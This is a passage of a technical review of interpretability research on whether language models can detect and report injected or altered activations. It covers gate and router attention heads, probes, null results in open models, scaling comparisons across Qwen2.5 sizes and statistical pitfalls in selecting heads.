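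In the tests by Fornasiere and colleagues, DPO only made OLMo more reluctant to say "yes". In Macar and colleagues' concept-injection tests, it had the same effect but also made the "yes" answers informative. The results are compatible because Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed a whole sentence at every layer, which produces a strong signal that a model may need little training to use. Macar and colleagues added one vector at one layer, and OLMo's supervised version could not separate those trials from ordinary ones.

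### A trained vector that raises detection

Macar and colleagues also tested whether Gemma could report more injections than it normally does. They trained a bias vector and added the same vector to the output of the MLP block at layer 29 in every trial. The training used 400 concepts and 8,000 examples, half of which had no injection. The target reply named the concept if there was an injection and denied that there was an injection if there wasn't.

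On 100 concepts outside the training set, the vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points. The share of trials in which the model both reported the injection and named the concept rose by 54.7 points, and there were still no false positives. The researchers also found that weakening a model's tendency to refuse requests raises detection.

The bias vector is the same with and without an injection, so it carries no information about whether a concept was injected. Any difference between the answers has to come from how the rest of the model responds to the injected concept. Gemma must therefore carry usable information about many injections that it normally denies.

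It is less certain whether the vector strengthens the normal circuit. Macar and colleagues think it mainly amplifies existing components, because the same layers remain important when it is present. But the vector also keeps the strongest gate low, generally pushes the model towards "yes", and shifts much of the effect to features in the last few layers. A strong intervention may use a path that the unmodified model rarely uses, as with the boosted planning features in Qwen-3. Singh and colleagues raise a related concern that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability.

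The vector's side effects suggest that it does not improve self-knowledge in general. In one test, the prompt contained a hint that changed the model's answer. With the vector, the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning less often, with the rate falling from 37.5% to 21.5% on one set of questions and from 44.6% to 19.4% on another. In a second test, the researchers wrote replies and presented them as the model's own. The model recognised 36.3% of these replies as foreign without the vector and 16.1% with it. Its answers also became much shorter in both tests. The vector appears to make the model more assertive, which helps with injected concepts but hurts where the correct answer requires doubt or longer reasoning.

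### Reporting whether and where in three smaller models

Zou and colleagues studied attention heads instead of MLP features. In their localisation task, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B had to name which one of ten tokens contained an injected concept, or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so they didn't need another model to grade it. The task separates reporting whether something changed from reporting where.

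They labelled the ten tokens with digits, letters or number words, each in normal and shuffled order. The first two rows of the table give the range over all six label sets. The other rows use digits in normal order.

| Result | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right token after a concept injection | 44–65% | 27–72% | 39–84% |
| Names a token without an injection | 3–27% | 3–87% | 0–50% |
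| Right token, concept injection, digits | 48% | 72% | 84% |
| Right token, random direction, digits | 0.8% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Any token, random direction, digits | 3.4% | 24.9% | 4.6% |
| Any token, no injection, digits | 3.3% | 30.0% | 6.7% |

The error rates without an injection are imprecise because each comes from only 30 prompts, so a single error changes the rate by 3.3 percentage points. Even so, Llama's answers are clearly unreliable with some labels.

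When the researchers injected the random directions, which had the same length as the concept vectors, the models named a token about as often as they did with no injection, so the size of the change can't explain the reports. An odd word in the text can't explain them either. When the researchers replaced one of the ten tokens with the concept word or a random word, the models named its position at most about 11% of the time. In Godet's task, by contrast, a sentence with typing errors easily misled Qwen2.5-14B, but that task did not offer "none" as an answer.

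### Gate heads and router heads

Zou and colleagues first looked for heads that affect whether the model names any token. They searched the middle layers of each model twice, each time for the 32 heads (3% to 4% of all heads) that together had the largest effect. In one search, they copied head outputs from a run with an injection into a run without one, and looked for the heads that most increased reports. In the other, they copied outputs in the opposite direction and looked for the heads that most reduced reports. The two sets share about half their heads, and the researchers call both sets gate heads.

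Copying the gate heads' outputs from an injected run made the models name a token more often on new concepts and prompts. The share of trials in which they did so rose from 10.6% to 41.8% in Qwen, from 37.2% to 69.3% in Llama and from 12.2% to 62.6% in Gemma. On validation data, equal numbers of random heads from the same layers had smaller effects. This control matters because a search among many heads could find an effective set by luck.

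To find the heads that affect where the model locates the change, the researchers then reset one head at a time during an injection and measured how much accuracy fell. Resetting most heads made almost no difference, but resetting one or two in a slightly later layer reduced accuracy sharply. These are the router heads, which attend to the token just after the altered one, where earlier layers have already copied information about the change.

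To test what the router heads do, Zou and colleagues injected a concept at one token and forced the routers to attend to the position after a different token. Qwen then named the second token in 63% of trials and Llama did so in 70%. Gemma named the second token in 36% of trials and still named the original in 28%, so its report must depend partly on other components.

### When the location is present but the report is blocked

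The clearest evidence of a blocked signal comes from changing both groups of heads at once. In a run with an injection, the researchers reset the gate heads to their values from a run without one, but gave the router heads outputs from an injected run, so the routers carried a location.

| Run | Qwen3-4B answers "none" | Llama-3.1-8B answers "none" | Gemma-3-12B answers "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
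| Injection, nothing reset | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Injection, routers reset | 49.3% | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| Injection, gates reset, routers carry a location | 76.3% | 53.9% | 73.7% |
| Injection, gates and routers reset | 83.4% | 61.4% | 79.4% |
| No injection | 89.4% | 62.8% | 87.8% |

Resetting the gates makes "none" a much more common answer, and supplying a location through the routers reverses only a small part of this effect. So a model can have the location in the heads that normally help to report it and still answer that nothing changed. Resetting the gates doesn't always prevent a report, since Qwen and Gemma still named a token in about a quarter of these trials.

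Crossed patching confirms that the gates make a report more likely and the routers largely determine which token it names. In a run without an injection, Zou and colleagues replaced the gates' outputs with those from an injection at one token, such as token 3, and the routers' outputs with those from an injection at another, such as token 7. The models named the routers' token in 38% to 40% of trials and the gates' token in 3% to 5%.

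### Why the gate heads miss some concepts

Zou and colleagues also asked why some concepts lead to fewer correct reports. They compared 100 concepts that the models located well with 100 that they located poorly. The poorly located concepts might cause smaller changes inside the models.

An attention head gives a token more weight when the token's key matches the head's query, a vector that represents what the head is looking for. If an injection changes the key, the token's score changes by approximately

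Δs ≈ σ · (v · q) / √d

where σ is the size of the main change in the keys, v is its direction, q is the query and d is the number of dimensions. A large change has no effect if v is at right angles to q.

In Qwen, σ was only 1.22 times larger for the well-located concepts, but v · q was 1.80 times larger. These changes were also more concentrated on the right token, so its score rose by 1.70 on average, compared with 0.32 for the other group. Before normalisation, attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score. A rise of 1.70 therefore multiplies a token's weight relative to unaffected tokens by about 5.5, while 0.32 multiplies it by about 1.4.

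The other two models show smaller differences of the same kind. In all three, the groups differ more in how well the gate heads read the injected change than in how much the injection changes the activations. A similar pattern holds for the information the heads copy once they attend to a token. When the researchers removed the five largest components of this change from the gate heads' outputs, correct reports fell from 48.3% to 5.1% in Qwen and from 83.7% to 13.5% in Gemma, but only from 69.3% to 57.4% in Llama.

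In these findings, the injection changes the activations, but the heads that would pass the change on barely respond to it. This failure occurs earlier in the circuit than one caused by a closed gate.

### Comparing the two accounts

The two studies use "gate" for different components. In Gemma3-27B, gate features are late MLP features that promote "no" until an injection suppresses them. In the three smaller models, gate heads are middle-layer attention heads that make a report more likely when they respond to an injection. Frank's gate for political topics is a third kind, which helps trigger a learned way of answering.

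Macar and colleagues may have found MLP features, and Zou and colleagues attention heads, because their tasks differed. In Lindsey's procedure, which Macar and colleagues followed, the injection covers the question itself, so MLP blocks at the last token can respond to it directly. Zou and colleagues altered a single earlier token, so attention had to carry the change to the answer. They also changed 32 heads together, whereas Macar and colleagues tested one head or one layer at a time and could have missed an effect shared among many heads. Nobody has tested whether gate heads pass their signal to gate features in the same model.

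Zou and colleagues criticise the earlier study for relying on transcoders, whose features may not match the model's own computation. Macar and colleagues reduced this problem by making their changes in the original model. The finding that the MLP block at layer 45 is important doesn't depend on transcoders, but the division into carriers and gates does. The second criticism is that the language model used to grade free-form replies may have misjudged some of them. Reading the answer from one token avoids this problem but limits the result to a fixed list of answers.

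Selection is a larger problem in the study by Zou and colleagues. They kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best, and they chose the injection layer and strength that gave the highest accuracy. Even the poorly located concepts came from the 3,000 words that did best in a first round. Macar and colleagues did not screen their 500 concepts in this way. They focused on Gemma3-27B because transcoders were openly available for it, but it also did better on the task than other open models of similar size.

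The studies also provide evidence on whether models detect any unusual change or only certain kinds. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey suggested a mechanism that responds when activations differ from what is expected in context, perhaps only along certain directions. Zou and colleagues take their random-direction results as evidence against a general anomaly detector. However, half of the trials in Rubin and colleagues' experiment used random directions, and the base model located 89.6% of injections overall. Even if it was right on every concept trial, it must have located at least 79% of the random injections. Those injections covered a whole sentence, so models may need a larger disturbance to detect changes in directions that their heads don't read well.

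Neither circuit shows whether a model represents its own state or merely reacts to an irregularity, the question Singh and colleagues raised. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal anomaly can be the first stage of introspection. They argue that the models do not translate the change directly into an answer, because a location alone is not enough to produce a report. That is a reasonable conclusion about the circuit, but a simple program could have the same structure if it found the most unusual number in a list and printed its position only when a separate measurement exceeded a limit.

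Both studies explain why a model that sometimes reports an injection fails to do so on other trials, but not why another model never reports one. Gate features that promote "no" could explain why the "yes" signal falls in the last layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but that model may have no such circuit. To find out, researchers would need to identify features in those layers that promote "no" and show that suppressing them makes the model answer "yes" after an injection but not without one.

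## Open models whose activations show a change their answers miss

The two circuit studies used models that report at least some injections. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and found that none could report when he had altered its activations. Linear probes did detect the changes in both models where he trained them. He concludes that the information is inside the models but does not reach their answers. The missing reports are well documented for two of the eight models. The probes are weaker evidence because they may detect only the alteration itself.

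### One measurement from start to finish

Ferrara takes his prompts from twelve existing benchmarks, on subjects such as arithmetic, science and programming. A measurement has five steps:

1. The unmodified model processes a benchmark question, such as a school arithmetic problem, and Ferrara stores its activations and its answer.
2. He runs the same question again and alters one component. This is usually the residual stream at layer 16, but some experiments alter an attention head or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary model that breaks activations into readable units much as a transcoder does.
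3. He asks the model whether its computation changed and how confident it is. In the main version, this question comes before the model has written anything.
4. A program reads the reply, which has to follow a fixed format, as "change" or "no change".
5. He compares the reply with one from a sham run, which has the same question but no alteration.

The alterations scale activations, set them to zero, add noise to them or replace them. Unlike Lindsey's, they don't add a known concept, so the model has no concept to name.

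Let H be the share of altered runs in which the model reports a change, and F the share of sham runs. For yes/no replies, the AUROC is then

AUROC = H(1 − F) + ½[HF + (1 − H)(1 − F)] = ½ + ½(H − F)

The first term covers pairs in which only the altered run gets a "yes", and the second counts ties as half. A model that reports a change in 30% of altered runs and 10% of sham runs scores 0.60, while one that always reports a change scores 0.50. Ferrara also gives d′, which is the difference between H and F after converting both to positions on a normal curve. At chance, d′ is zero.

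### Controls for disturbance and for visible text

The sham runs guard against models that always report an alteration. A second control compares the real alteration with a random one, to test whether a model detects that particular alteration or only a general disturbance. Many studies, including the one by Zou and colleagues, give the random vector the same length as the real one. Ferrara objects that a random vector of equal length usually disturbs a model less. He proposes adjusting the random vector until it changes the model's next-token probabilities as much as the real alteration does. He measures this change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

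The third control is an unaltered model that sees only the visible text. If an alteration makes a model write nonsense, any reader could guess that something went wrong, so the altered model's report counts as genuine only if it is more accurate than the unaltered model's guess.

Ferrara carried out only the sham control in full.

| Control | What he carried out |
|---|---|
| Sham runs | All eight models |
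| Random alteration of equal effect | Achieved for Qwen2.5-7B (divergence 0.231, target 0.234). About 40% too strong for Mistral-7B (0.080, target 0.057). The other six models got a random vector of length 1. |
| Text-only observer | The weakest of three planned observers, a copy of the same model. In the main version it sees only the benchmark question. |

These gaps would matter more if a model had passed the first test. The other two controls are for ruling out other explanations of a success, and there is no success when reports don't differ between altered and sham runs.

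### What the 78,000 measurements cover

The study contains over 78,000 measurements, most of them from an experiment on two models. The table counts complete pairs, in which both the altered run and its sham produced a readable reply about whether anything had changed.

| Experiment | Models | Complete pairs | d′ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several strengths, layer 16 | Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B | 11,216 | 0.004 (0.002 to 0.006) |
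| Mostly one strength, layer 16 | All eight | 508 | 0.000 (−0.041 to 0.043) |
| Three kinds of component, layers 8 to 31 | Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B | 1,113 | 0.022 (0.000 to 0.046) |

The headline AUROC of about 0.5007 comes from the first row. It means the two models reported a change only 0.14 percentage points more often in altered runs than in sham runs.

For the other six models, the evidence in the second row is thin, with only 10 to 88 pairs each. Gemma-2-9B replied "yes" in just two of 88 altered runs there and in none of the shams, yet this gives a d′ of 0.53, which could be mistaken for moderate ability. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, failed to give a readable reply in more than 80% of trials, so the study provides almost no evidence about models of that size.

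The paper's model count also varies between eight and nine. The ninth is Qwen3-14B, which Ferrara excluded from all reported estimates because only 5 of its 384 replies were readable. The model began with a chain of reasoning that used up its 128-token limit. The paper's count of 216 evaluations still includes it (9 models × 12 benchmarks × 2 versions), while the count of 3,072 runs fits eight models.

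In the eight-model experiment, every readable reply from Qwen2.5-7B was "no change", whether or not there was an alteration. Mistral-7B's replies indicated a change in 95% of altered runs and 89% of sham runs. Because Ferrara scored the written replies, not the underlying probabilities, an alteration could have shifted the log-odds of "yes" in either model without changing the reply.

The random alterations did affect some other models' replies. GLM-4-9B reported a change in 38% of these runs, compared with 6.7% of the targeted alterations and 4 of 88 shams. Scored against the shams, the random alterations would give an AUROC of about 0.67. Ferrara attributes such responses to general disturbance. He didn't ask the altered models unrelated questions, so a bias toward answering yes could also explain these responses. Either way, the null result applies only to the alterations he chose.

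### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing the smallest effect that would matter and testing whether the data rule out anything that large. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a medical example. Patients with back pain begin to feel slightly better when their pain falls by 9 mm on a 100 mm scale. If a trial shows that a treatment changes pain by less than 9 mm in either direction, doctors can treat it as equivalent to no treatment, even though its effect may not be exactly zero. A small trial whose interval ran from −15 to 19 mm would also be non-significant, but it would not rule out a useful benefit.

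The usual method runs two one-sided tests, one against each limit. Ferrara doesn't set the limits in advance, as Lakens advises, and instead reports the narrowest ones his data support. His estimate is 0.07 percentage points above chance, and his published limits imply a standard error of about 0.022 points. At a significance level of 0.0001, the limit is therefore

0.07 + 3.72 × 0.022 ≈ 0.15 percentage points

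An AUROC of 0.5015 would be useless for monitoring a model, so it matters little here that he chose the limit afterwards. An ordinary significance test would have been misleading. The interval for d′ in the first row excludes zero, but with over 11,000 pairs, even a negligible difference can be significant. Lakens describes effects like this, which differ from zero but are too small to matter.

The 0.15-point limit allows only for sampling error, but the treatment of unreadable replies makes a larger difference. Ferrara's main analysis drops any pair with an unreadable reply. When he counted these replies as "no change", d′ fell from 0.004 to −0.122, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.48. It fell because altered runs produced more unreadable replies than sham runs and so gained more "no change" replies, which isn't evidence of detection. Given this sensitivity, the data place the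 AUROC within about two percentage points of chance, not within 0.15.

### Probes and a model trained to report

Ferrara trained linear probes on activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B to test whether they could distinguish altered runs from sham runs. He trained each probe on 144 activation vectors and tested it on 48 new ones. At layer 16, where the alteration took place, the probe was right 95.8% of the time for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral. For each model, he also retrained the probe 200 times on shuffled labels, and none of those probes did as well.

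The probes improved in later layers. They made no errors at layers 20 and 24 in either model, or at Mistral's last layer, layer 31. Qwen has 28 layers, and Ferrara doesn't report a probe for the last one. No errors in 48 trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

He also checked that his procedure could register a correct report. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 800 examples, half of them altered, and tested it on 100 random directions it hadn't seen. The model was right in all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials, for an AUROC of about 1.0. The format and scoring therefore don't prevent a model from reporting a change.

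Unlike in the main experiments, Ferrara always replaced the activations of the first three tokens at layer 16 with a random direction in this check, so the fine-tuned model may have learned to recognise that one edit. In Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman's *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, a small open model learned to detect concept vectors with 100% accuracy, but training on detection alone showed limited transfer to naming the concept.

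### A probe can read the edit itself

A successful probe doesn't show that the model had registered a change. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so whatever an experimenter adds at layer 16 stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it. Let e be the edit. At a later layer, the difference between an altered and an ordinary run is

difference = e + (later outputs with the edit − later outputs without it)

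The first term, e, is the change the experimenter made, and the second is the model's response to it. A probe can use either term, and one that relied on e would succeed at the last layer even if no component had reacted to the edit.

These models rescale the residual stream at each token to a standard size before each layer. If an experimenter doubles the whole stream at one position, the next attention layer receives almost exactly the same input as before, but a probe on the raw activations could still detect the edit from their size alone.

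Ferrara's data provide some evidence for the second term. The alterations changed the models' next-token predictions, so they affected later computation. The rise in Mistral's probe accuracy from 75% to 100% also suggests that later layers made the difference easier to read. But a model can respond to an edit without representing that an edit took place. Similarly, an observer could measure that a person given weaker glasses reads more slowly, whether or not that person has noticed the new lenses.

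Ferrara argues that the information is available where the model would have to form its report. But the model forms its answer at the last token, and his probes averaged over all the prompt tokens, including the positions he edited. Rubin and colleagues read only positions they hadn't altered, and they still recovered the location of an injection from untrained networks. With one set of injections, their probes identified the altered sentence in 20.6% to 28.9% of trials on new numbered text, where chance is 11.1%. When they removed the sentence numbers, accuracy fell to between 11.1% and 12.2%. The probes had learned a trace specific to that layout rather than a general sign of disturbance.

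Fornasiere and colleagues take a similar view of their own experiments. They expect a simple probe could easily distinguish dropout from Gaussian noise, and they think the real puzzle is how a model connects that difference to words.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, offer some evidence on what fine-tuning adds. They trained Gemma 2 9B to report injections, then worked out how an injected vector changes as it passes through the layers. Adding the predicted result at layer 41 made the trained model report an injection, while adding the original vector or random noise did not. Injected vectors change in a similarly predictable way in the untrained model, but adding the result predicted for that model didn't trigger a report. They conclude that training redirects an existing flow of information towards a report. If the same is true of Ferrara's models, the untrained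 ones carry the effects of an edit forward but have nothing that turns those effects into a "yes". This would differ from the blocked reports that Zou and colleagues demonstrated.

### Confidence that falls while the answer stays the same

One of Ferrara's results comes from the models' replies and doesn't depend on a probe. Qwen2.5-7B answered "no change" in all 94 readable altered trials and all 96 shams, but its stated confidence averaged 0.62 in the altered trials and 0.86 in the shams. Using confidence to separate the two gives an AUROC of 0.647. Altering the model seems to have lowered its stated confidence without changing its answer.

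The page for Ferrara's software, *OWMI* (2026), records that he corrected his interpretation of this result after the first release. He had found that the model's confidence predicted whether its reply was correct. A model that always says "no change" is correct in exactly the sham trials, so predicting whether its reply is correct is the same as separating sham trials from altered ones, and isn't evidence that the model knows how reliable it is.

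The alteration may also have lowered the model's confidence in all its answers. Godet found that strong injections can make models less certain of unrelated answers, and *Introspection or entropy?* reports the same effect. A suitable control would apply the same alteration and ask how confident the model is that, say, Paris is the capital of France.

The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 96 sham trials are 24 benchmark questions, each run four times. The model always picks its most likely token and a sham changes nothing, so the four replies to each question should be the same. Ferrara calculated the interval for the AUROC, 0.572 to 0.723, as if every reply were independent. If the four runs of each question were identical in both conditions, the interval would be roughly 0.50 to 0.80. Ferrara also picked this model as the highest of eight, and the second highest, GLM-4-9B,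 scored only 0.571. The result is worth repeating on the 384 questions of his larger experiment before anyone relies on it.

### Why similar models succeed on other tests

Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters can often identify which token or sentence an experimenter has changed. Several differences between the experiments could explain why Ferrara's models did much worse.

Ferrara may have missed the layers in which models of this size do best. His main experiments altered layer 16, and the earliest layer he tried was layer 8. Hahami and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B could locate injections only in roughly its first six layers. Fornasiere and colleagues found that disturbing only the first third of a model's layers gave slightly better localisation than disturbing all of them.

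The kind of alteration also affects how often a model locates it, but the alteration doesn't have to represent a meaningful concept. Rubin and colleagues injected vectors at the seventh layer of OLMo 3 32B, and the model located 42.8% of concept vectors and 32.6% of random directions, both far above chance. Their injections were four times as large as a typical activation and covered a whole sentence. Nobody has tested whether models can locate scaling, the alteration used in Ferrara's largest experiment.

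Ferrara also asked harder questions. His models had to judge a single prompt, with no unaltered sentence for comparison. He also asked for the number of the layer where the change was, and the models declined to name one in 967 of 1,184 trials. A model can read sentence numbers in its prompt, but it can't identify layers from the text.

Fornasiere and colleagues did get informative yes/no answers about single sentences. At the highest strengths they tested, five of their eight models reported a change at least 66% of the time for dropout and at least 96% for noise, compared with at most 12.6% when there was no change. Llama-3.1-8B, the only model that produced results in both studies, was one of the three that did less well, so the two studies roughly agree on that model.

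The format of the reply explains another difference. Qwen3-14B gave Ferrara almost no usable replies, but it located altered sentences perfectly for Fornasiere and colleagues. They wrote the beginning of its answer and read off the next token, so it could not start a chain of reasoning.

Positive studies also tend to report their best settings, whereas Ferrara pooled results across settings. In Hahami and colleagues' ten-sentence test, the untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters located every injection at its best combination of layer and strength, but only 16.8% on average across all combinations. Ferrara broke down his third experiment by layer and component type, and no group was clearly above chance. But if detection worked only in a narrow range of layers and strengths, those averages could still hide it.

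Small size can't fully explain null results. The blog post *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* reports no successes in 400 concept-injection trials on a 405-billion-parameter model. A more direct test of Ferrara's null result would scale the activations of one sentence among several in Qwen2.5-7B, starting from the first layers, and ask the model which sentence had changed.

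## Size, training and controls compared across the cases

Ferrara's null result is the last of eight cases in which a model's internals don't match its answers, or seem not to. The experiments used different models, tasks and interventions, so their numbers aren't on the same scale. The table compares what the researchers found and the main alternative explanation not yet ruled out. The memory-routing results come from *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), and the Llama-3.1-8B results come from the revised Llama study, *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025).

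| Study and model | Signal | Behaviour | Strongest causal test | Main confound left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen, Qwen-3 4B and 8B | Features for the planned noun | Often "a" where "an" is correct | Zeroing the features makes "an" less likely; boosting them makes it more likely | Boosting may push the model outside its normal range |
| *Where's the Plan?*, Gemma-3 1B and 4B | Rhyme readable at the line break | The rhyme follows the last word of the line | Replacing the line break's activations redirects at most 1% of rhymes | The original last word stays in the prompt |
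| Mao and colleagues, Qwen-3 0.6B | Routing features | Routes memories, sometimes badly | Zeroing ten features gives a causal gap of 0.259 | They tested only correct decisions |
| Frank, GLM-4-9B | Probe separates sensitive topics | Mostly accurate, neutral answers | Changing the topic direction alters answers in at least three of four models | The probe may only detect China |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | "Yes" rises from 0.2% to 0.3% | Most likely answer stays "no" | Injecting into the cache, then removing the vector before the question | Control questions started from much lower log-odds |
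| Hahami and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Location of the injection | Yes-bias on yes/no questions; up to 88% correct on location | Moving the injection through ten sentences in turn | The model may choose whichever sentence is odd |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma3-27B | Features that promote "no" become less active | Reports 38% of injections | Restoring 200 features cuts detection from 39.5% to 10.1% | The features may respond to any question answered "no" |
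| Ferrara, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B | Probe separates altered runs | Reports at chance | None on the signal itself | The probe may read the edit |

These causal tests support different conclusions. In the planning, memory and Gemma3-27B studies, researchers changed the signal and the output changed. Patching the line break also changed the signal, but the rhyme stayed the same. In the cache and localisation experiments, researchers showed that an injection affects the output but not how it does so, because they controlled the injection but not the components that carried it to the answer.

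### What decides whether a signal reaches the output

A signal can fail to change the output because the model has a stronger preference for another answer. Mid-sized Qwen-3 models lean towards "a", and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B starts with a strong preference for "no". A stronger signal or a different prompt may overcome such a preference. A signal can also fail because no later component uses it, in which case amplifying it has no effect. The rhyme information at the line break seems to go unused in this way in most models.

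The model size at which signals start to affect the output varies between cases. Routing features affect decisions at 0.6 billion parameters, while reliable use of "an" appears at 14 billion.

Comparisons between models of the same size show the effects of training more clearly. GLM-4-9B and GLM-Z1-9B share an architecture but answer political questions differently, and OLMo-3.1-32B began to report injections accurately only after preference training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing the direction that makes Gemma3-27B refuse requests raised its detection of weak injections from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false reports from 0% to 7.3%. Four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters gave similar results. The number of parameters stayed the same, so size can't explain the low detection rate before the change.

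### Two size series that disagree

Two independent researchers have tested concept injection across the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Both are small projects published as blog posts. In the open-introspection project, ostegm scored 24,600 trials with four concepts and several layers and strengths. *Same size, different mind*, by bamdad, used six concepts, one layer and one strength, with 216 trials per model in each condition.

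| Qwen2.5 model | ostegm: net detection | ostegm: refusals | bamdad: names the concept | bamdad: claims to detect a thought | bamdad: coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B Instruct | −34.8% | 19.8% | 0% | 13.0% | 0.5% |
| 1.5B Instruct | −12.8% | 19.5% | 0% | 2.3% | 16.7% |
| 3B Instruct | +28.4% | 3.5% | 0% | 17.6% | 86.1% |
| 7B Instruct | +31.3% | 3.1% | 0% | 30.6% | 59.7% |
| 14B Instruct | +41.1% | 0.2% | 0% | 2.3% | 89.4% |
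| 32B Instruct | −48.8% | 43.9% | 0% | 47.2% | 94.4% |
| 32B Coder | +58.5% | 0% | 2.3% | not given | not given |

ostegm's net detection is the share of injected trials in which the model notices and identifies the concept, minus the share of uninjected trials that it fails. The first positive score is at 3B and the highest is the 32B Coder's. ostegm concludes that the ability grows with size but that training to refuse can hide it.

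The score of −48.8% for the 32B Instruct model is mostly a result of the grading. The grader counted a refusal, such as a statement that an AI has no thoughts, as a failure even when there was no injection. But a model that denies having thoughts has not made a false report. This model refused about 65% of uninjected trials and made false reports in only 0.8% of the others. If we count those refusals as correct, the score becomes

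net detection ≈ 15.9% − (0.35 × 0.8%) ≈ 15.6%

ostegm instead excludes the refusals, which gives 20.0%. Either way, the Instruct series rises from 3B to 14B and then falls. Excluding refusals also turns the 1.5B model's score positive, at 13.2%, so even the starting point of 3B depends on the scoring.

First-order leakage could account for some of the successes. Averaged over the 3B, 7B and 14B models, net detection was 66.2% for "silence" but only 16.8% for "ocean". A model asked whether it notices anything unusual can easily write about quiet, and a vector for silence makes this more likely even if the model detects nothing. The published size series has no controls with random vectors or unrelated questions that could rule this out.

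bamdad found no growth in naming at all. The Instruct models never named the injected concept, while the 32B Coder named it in 5 of 216 trials. bamdad gives an interval of 1.4% to 2.8% for this rate, but those figures match the lowest and highest of three runs (1 and 2 successes in 72). A standard 95% interval is about 1% to 5%, and Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.06 for 5 successes against none. The difference between the two 32B models could therefore be luck, as bamdad acknowledges.

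The 32B Instruct model also claimed to detect a thought in 47.2% of trials with an injection and in none without one. That difference is far too large to be chance, but bamdad asked no unrelated questions, so the injection could have just made the model more likely to say yes to any question.

The two projects' results for the 32B Coder, 58.5% and 2.3%, show how much depends on the choice of concepts, layers, strengths and grading. Both projects found that the Coder did better than the Instruct model, which suggests that fine-tuning matters, but they tested the same pair of models, so the results can't show which part of the fine-tuning is responsible. Neither series isolates the effect of size. Refusals jumped from 0.2% at 14B to 43.9% at 32B, which is enough to distort any comparison between those sizes.

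### When the scoring rule creates a threshold

The argument that Schaeffer and colleagues made in 2023 about exact-match scoring applies equally to a rule that requires a reply to be coherent, report an injection and name the right concept. Suppose that a model meets each of these three conditions independently with probability p:

| p | Chance of meeting all three (p³) | Expected successes in 216 trials |
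|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 2 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 27 |
| 80% | 51% | 111 |

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) derives how far such a rule can delay an apparent threshold. An answer with k parts is up to k times as likely to contain an error as a single part. If the error on each part falls with model size λ in proportion to λ^(−α), the model may need to be up to k^(1/α) times as large to bring the error on the whole answer down to the original level for one part. With three parts and α = 0.5, that is up to nine times as large.

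The 0.5B model in bamdad's series gave a coherent reply in about 1 of 216 trials. Scoring required a coherent reply, so the model could hardly have scored above zero whatever it detected. But the 32B Instruct model was coherent in 94% of trials and still named no concept, so the coherence requirement alone doesn't explain why scores stayed flat across the whole series.

Later work found jumps that do not depend on strict scoring. Du and colleagues replied to Schaeffer in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) by replacing accuracy on multiple-choice tests with the probability of the right answer and with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of predicted probabilities. The models still did no better than guessing until their training loss fell below a certain level. The study covered models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters,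 according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, and found that the results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous score. Both Qwen2.5 series have only one Instruct model at each size, so an apparent effect of size could instead come from an unlucky training run.

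### Fifty-eight false hits among 1,152 heads

Researchers looking for a circuit often test every component and keep the ones with the largest effects. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,152 heads. If none of them mattered and a researcher tested each at the 5% level, the expected number of significant results would be

1,152 × 0.05 ≈ 58

The most extreme of these useless heads would typically lie about 3.3 standard errors from zero, which would look convincing in isolation.

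If ten heads do matter and the test finds 80% of them, it returns 8 real heads and about 57 false ones. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each head would need a p-value below 0.00004, or an effect about 4.1 standard errors from zero. This excludes almost all false hits but can also discard real heads with small effects. Alternatively, the researcher can use held-out selection and test the 65 selected heads again on new prompts. About 6 of the 8 real heads and 3 of the 57 false ones should pass again.

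The same problem affects reports of a best layer or strength. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that an ordinary confidence interval around the best of many results is too optimistic. It recommends publishing corrected intervals next to the uncorrected estimates.

*ObserverBench* (2026) is a good example of held-out selection. It ranked 784 heads by how strongly they attended to a target value, ablated the top 32 one at a time, and kept eight. Ablating those eight on 256 new prompts reduced the model's preference for the target much more than ablating matched heads from the same layers did.

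A result that holds on new prompts of the same kind may not hold on other kinds. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) searched for heads in a model that processes both images and text. Two random halves of the data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads, but changing the type of question left a median of only 55 in common. A stable effect may also not be specific to one task. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), the ranking of 144 heads was almost the same on held-out data (correlation 0.974), but the evidence that the top five mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was inconclusive (p = 0.078).

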